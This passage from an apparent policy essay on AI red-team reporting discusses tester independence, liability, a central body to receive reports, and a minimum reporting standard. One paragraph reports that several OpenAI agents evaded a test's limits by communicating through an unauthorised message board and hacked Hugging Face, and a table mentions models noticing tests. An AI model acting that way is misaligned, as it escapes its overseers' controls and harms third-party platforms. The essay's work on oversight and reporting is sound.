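METR disclosed all these terms, so readers can take them into account. Every red-team report should do the same, with fields for who chose the testers, who paid them, who set the scope and who could change the text. A single label such as "independent" is not enough. Longpre and Appel distinguish in-house testing, contracted research and research with no contract, and they acknowledge grey areas. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 falls in a grey area because METR had an agreement with Anthropic but received no payment.

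METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that disclosure does not solve the problem, and thinks these ties would disqualify many METR staff under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

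METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes, but it doesn't resolve the problem that a reviewer's authority can be revoked. If a company can veto a review, the public sees only the reviews it allowed, so frank published reviews can't show how often it used the veto. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company. These changes are improvements, but they still depend on Anthropic's consent.

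Candid developers can also be at a disadvantage. Suppose one vendor pays five specialists for six weeks and publishes 31 findings, while its rival publishes a sentence about "extensive red teaming". Journalists and competitors can then quote any of the 31 findings against the first vendor. A buyer can reduce this disadvantage by asking both vendors the same questions and treating a blank answer as a reason for concern.

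A law that requires the same minimum from every developer would establish a common reporting standard more reliably than leaving the choice to companies. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) raises the question of whether the law should require independent safety testing or let companies decide for themselves whether their models need it.

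CSET considers liability as another incentive, since developers who had to pay for the harm their models cause would have more reason to test thoroughly. But CSET warns that the harm is hard to quantify and that liability may not make companies more open. It might even make them less willing to record findings, because a list of known flaws could become evidence in court. Liability would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep and report results.

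### A body to receive and compare reports

In 2024 Lee proposed that developers send red-team results to a central body, along with detailed logs of how they had addressed the problems. The body would judge whether the remedies worked and compare reports on different models. Its scale would measure how much more harm a motivated person could do with a model than with the internet alone. Lee also suggested accepting voluntary reports from the public, as incident-reporting systems do in other sectors.

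No organisation today has the authority to collect every developer's red-team results and check them against one another. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers under EU law, California receives certain summaries, and CERT/CC coordinates responses to individual flaws.

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026), wrote to the UK government to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient.

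A body that receives red-team reports would need the power to demand missing information, replay attacks, and have other people label a sample of the judge's decisions. Without these powers, it could only archive the reports. It would also need secure storage and staff who understand the tests. Even then, it couldn't rank models by success rates from incompatible tests, or count flaws reliably while developers use conflicting categories.

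Cotra argues that appointing auditors may be premature, because developers don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or refute, and the science of how humans might lose control of AI is very young. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be transparent, because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine.

This objection is strongest for broad conclusions such as "the risk of losing control is low", and much weaker for the number of tries, the version tested or whether a repair worked, which a competent official could check now. It is also a reason to limit secrecy, because if all the transcripts went to a closed office, outside researchers would learn nothing from them and testing methods might improve more slowly. The body should publish whatever it safely can, including common mistakes in tests and old attacks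 that no longer work on any widely used model.

### A common minimum with local additions

A single detailed standard would be hard to agree on because there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming, according to Majumdar and colleagues. A short common minimum is more realistic. It would require every report to state the threat model, give the facts needed to interpret its attack success rate, and disclose who controlled the test. Particular users could then add their own fields. A hospital might ask for results on drug doses, and a public body in Quebec might ask for tests in French. The French tests would matter because most testing is still limited to English, as Majumdar and colleagues note.

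The minimum reporting standard should label each missing entry "not measured", "withheld" or "not applicable", because software can't distinguish these cases if all three appear as an empty field. For anything withheld, the developer would give the reason and name any outsider who has seen it.

Vendors may do only the minimum that the form requires. Buyers can limit this by giving credit for stronger evidence when they compare offers. The risk is also smaller if the form requires a description of what testers did instead of prescribing a particular test, because vendors would then have to disclose that an exercise lasted only an hour.

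The obstacles differ in how much such a format could achieve:

| Obstacle | What a format could do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems change | Identify the configuration and give an expiry date | Money for retests, contracts that require notice of changes |
| Findings work only sometimes | Record successes and tries | Access to old versions |
| Models notice tests | Record visible signs of it | Research into more realistic tests |
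| Secrecy | Show what is missing and why | Trusted reviewers, or a legal right to see the rest |
| Legal risk | State the testers' rules of engagement | Safe harbours, preferably in law |
| Incentives | Disclose who chose, paid and edited | Independent funding, equal duties for all developers |
| No receiving body | Make reports easier to compare | Legal authority, skilled staff and secure storage |

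The obstacles in the first two rows are the best ones to address first. Testers already have most of the information, recording it reveals few secrets, and buyers can ask for it in their next contract without waiting for a new law. Secrecy and incentives are harder to address because the companies that control the evidence often benefit from keeping that control. A public body could start with a narrower right to inspect the full record behind any red-team claim that a vendor uses to win a government contract.
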